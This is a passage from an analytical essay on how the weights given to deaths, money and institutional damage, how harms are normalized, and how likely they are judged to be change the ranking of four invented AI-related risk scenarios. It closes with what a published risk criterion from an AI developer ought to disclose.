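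B's total is $485 million higher than A's, and B has 45 more weighted deaths. At $13 million per death, the result is

100 × 485 ÷ (45 × 13) = 83%

The value of a death would therefore have to fall by 83%, to about $2.2 million, before the cyberattack (A) became the worse risk. That is far below the American figure, but above both the $1 million per casualty that the Delphi rubric implies at its lower boundaries and the $1.42 million that a country with a tenth of American incomes might use. Someone who used either of those lower figures would rank the cyberattack as worse than the pathogen.

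No such change can put C ahead of B. Even if deaths were given no weight, B and C would tie, because each has an expected financial loss of $100 million.

Institutional damage can reorder the list more easily. C's expected harm rises by $20 million for every $1 billion that people would pay to avoid a failed election, while it takes $200 billion of damage to raise D's by the same amount.

- C overtakes A if the institutional damage exceeds $8 billion, and B if it exceeds about $32 billion.
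- D overtakes A above $2.65 trillion, and B above $7.5 trillion.

For an invented country of 50 million people, the surveys in eight countries give a price of $216 billion to $1,360 billion for a year without free elections. At the highest price, C overtakes B if a failed election is as bad as nine days without free elections; at the lowest, it would have to be as bad as eight weeks. The Swiss risk analysis puts several months of lost confidence with general strikes at CHF 27 billion, which is close to the $32 billion at which C overtakes B. On these figures, C could easily be the worst of the four, although the price of losing all free elections is a rough guide to the harm from one disputed result.

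The estimate for D assumes that losing control of institutions is as bad as permanently losing free elections. At a discount rate of 3%, the eight prices have present values of $7.2 trillion to $45 trillion. D is worse than B at every price except China's, which is the lowest. D is also less bad than B if only lost output counts, since losing $167 billion a year forever has a present value of $5.6 trillion.

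C and D need less institutional damage to exceed the $200 million limit than to overtake B. C exceeds the limit once its institutional damage passes $4.7 billion, the equivalent of one to eight days without free elections. D exceeds it once its institutional damage passes $2 trillion, and even the calculation from lost output gives a figure that high. At almost any of these prices for institutional damage, all four scenarios therefore exceed the limit when harm is measured in money. For C and D, the result depends much more on whether the regulator prices institutional damage than on which price it picks.

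### What happens when researchers change the weights

Environmental scientists have tested this more thoroughly than AI researchers have. A life-cycle assessment adds up the damage from making, using and discarding a product, so it has to combine things like climate change and toxic pollution. Analysts usually normalize each kind of damage, which means dividing it by a reference amount such as the world's yearly total, and then multiply the result by a weight.

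Prado, Cinelli and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity to weighting in life cycle impact assessment (LCIA)*, compared five solar technologies using 1,000 random sets of weights. The weights had little effect on the ranking, but changing the assessment method moved amorphous silicon from last to first. With world totals as the reference and ten kinds of damage, each technology kept its usual rank in 79% to 98% of runs, and amorphous silicon came last in 98%. With another standard method, which covered 17 kinds of damage, amorphous silicon came first in 97.6% of runs.

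Amorphous silicon's last place was not well justified either. It did better than the winner, ribbon silicon, on seven of the ten kinds of damage and about equally well on two. It came last because its toxicity to marine life was so large after normalization that it dominated the total. Prado and colleagues then tried a method that compares the technologies in pairs and limits how much one bad result can affect the ranking. Amorphous silicon rose to second place, and no technology kept its rank in more than about 65% of runs. A ranking that stays the same under every set of weights may therefore only show that one kind of damage dominates the total.

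De Laurentiis, Amadei and colleagues (2023) found a similar result in a larger comparison, *Exploring alternative normalization approaches for life cycle assessment*. They scored 144 products with five sets of reference amounts and two sets of weights, and the reference amounts changed the contribution of each kind of damage more than the weights did. One of the five sets used estimates of how much damage the planet can bear instead of how much people currently cause.

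This choice would also matter for AI. If a regulator divided each expected harm by the existing yearly total for that harm, the $200 million of expected losses in scenario A would be 0.04% of the estimated $500 billion that cybercrime costs each year. The 50 expected deaths in B would be many times the usual number of deaths from biological attacks, which is close to zero. B would look enormous and A trivial, mainly because cybercrime is already common. Dividing each harm by its own limit avoids this, but the limits then determine how much weight each harm gets.

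National risk assessments give a more reassuring result. Wijnmalen (2009) reports that positions on the Dutch national risk chart stayed fairly stable when analysts varied the experts' upper and lower scores, the weights on the criteria and the numbers that stand for the letters A to E.

The four invented scenarios are less stable. The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts, a group of Dutch research institutes and government agencies, uses tenfold classes for deaths and costs in its *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022*. For example, 100 to 1,000 deaths is a C and more than 10,000 is an E. Suppose the failed election gets a D for democracy and the lost institutions get an E. Adding up the letters for deaths, costs and democracy, and ignoring likelihood, gives these orders:

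- If the letters count as 1 to 5: B (10), C (9), A (7), D (5)
- If each letter counts three times the one below: B (162), D (81), C (39), A (36)
- If each letter counts ten times the one below: B (20,000), D (10,000), C (1,110), A (1,100)

B ranks first in every version, but D moves from last to second. The final version fits the actual amounts best because the classes for deaths and costs are ten times apart.

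The way researchers ask for a ranking can also change it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 20th of 24 risks by severity. When the same panel chose the three risks that worried them most, this risk ranked eighth. One reason may be that experts could name any risk as a top concern, not just those they knew well. They may also have cared about things the rubric didn't measure.

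### Disputes about weights and disputes about probabilities

Two people who disagree about which risk is worse often can't tell whether they disagree about values or about facts. Suppose one adviser uses the figures above and ranks B ($750 million) over A ($265 million). A second adviser values a death at $20 million but thinks the pathogen attack has only a 0.001% chance. She gets $300 million for A and $110 million for B, so she ranks A over B.

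She puts a higher value on each life, even though she seems to care less about mass death. Swapping one input at a time shows why the advisers disagree. With her value of a death and the first adviser's probabilities, B is again far ahead, at $1.1 billion. They disagree about how likely the attack is, so a citizens' panel on values would not resolve the dispute.

The same method shows whether the value placed on a death or the probability is more uncertain for each scenario. Suppose reasonable values for a death run from $5 million to $20 million. Because there are some past cases of A and C, their probabilities could be wrong by only a factor of three either way, while those of B and D could be wrong by a factor of ten.

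- A: the weights move the total from $225 million to $300 million, and the probabilities move it from about $90 million to $800 million.
- B: the weights give $350 million to $1.1 billion, and the probabilities give $75 million to $7.5 billion.
- C: if a failed election is as bad as three months without free elections, the prices give $1.2 billion to $6.9 billion, a factor of about six. The probabilities give a factor of nine. Leaving the institutional damage out lowers the total to $105 million.
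- D: the election prices give $720 million to $4.5 billion, again a factor of about six, while the probabilities give a factor of 100. Leaving the damage out gives zero.

Probabilities are thus the larger source of disagreement in all four cases, as long as everyone counts institutional damage. When some people leave it out, that choice matters most for C and D.

The error ranges in this example are invented, but real ones may be wider. For weapons and cyberattacks, the Delphi experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 60 times the estimates from forecasting tournaments, partly because the definitions differed. The experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports more disagreement about risks without a historical record, such as concentration of power, than about risks with one, such as cybercrime.

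B fails all six tests, so the choice among these metrics does not change its verdict, but a different estimate of the pathogen attack's likelihood could. If the attack is 17 times less likely than assumed, B causes 2.9 expected deaths a year and passes all six. An error that large is well within the range of expert disagreement.

Even people who agree on both severity and likelihood may set different priorities. The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts rated more than 60 scenarios and found that the top risks differed depending on whether they were ranked by impact, likelihood or both. Flooding from the sea and a pandemic like COVID-19 had the greatest impact, while wildfires and a flu epidemic were among the likeliest. The top nine for impact and likelihood together included the pandemic, the wildfire and the flu epidemic, but not the sea flood. The analysts left the choice between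 these lists to policymakers.

By the same Dutch classes, C is "likely" over five years, at 9.6%, while B and D are "very unlikely", at just under 0.05%. A government would start with the election if it ranked threats by likelihood, and with the pathogen or the loss of its institutions if it ranked them by their worst outcome.

### What a published criterion should disclose

Life-cycle assessment has rules about weighting because companies use its scores to advertise. Weighting is optional under the international standard, ISO 14044 (Dias, Amadei and colleagues, 2025). Pizzol (2016) explains that this is partly because weights rest on value choices, which raises commercial and legal concerns. The standard also bars companies from publishing a single weighted score to claim that their product is better than a competitor's, so they have to show the separate results instead. ISO has since issued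 *Principles, requirements and guidelines for normalization, weighting and interpretation*, which covers how to choose weights, report them and check how much they matter.

An AI developer that says its model is within a risk limit is in a similar position, since it picks the method and profits from the result. A ban on totals would go too far, because a regulator may need one. But anyone who publishes a total should also publish:

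- the amount of each harm before conversion, with a range for its probability
- every weight, including the zeros, and who chose it
- the time horizon, the discount rate and any reference amounts behind the weights
- the limit, and whether it changed when the total began to include more kinds of harm
- the break-even value of any weight that could plausibly reverse the verdict

Harms counted as zero are the easiest to hide. A developer could truthfully report that scenario C causes $105 million of expected harm a year, well under the limit, without mentioning that this figure includes nothing for the election.

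Break-even values are also easier to read than a table of weights. *Using simulation to incorporate dynamic criteria into multiple criteria decision-making* (2020) varied the scores of several options 10,000 times, by up to 10% in either direction, and found its preferred option generally stable. It then summarized the result in one sentence: the option is best unless cost has more weight than local jobs, customer satisfaction and two measures of queuing combined. A reader can agree or disagree with that without training in statistics. For scenario C, the equivalent is that the risk is tolerable only if a failed national election is less bad than losing $4.7 billion.

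The sentence saying whether a different metric would change the verdict belongs next to the verdict rather than in an annex. Wijnmalen found that Dutch planners hardly used their own extensive sensitivity tests when deciding what to prepare for, possibly because the tests were too complicated.
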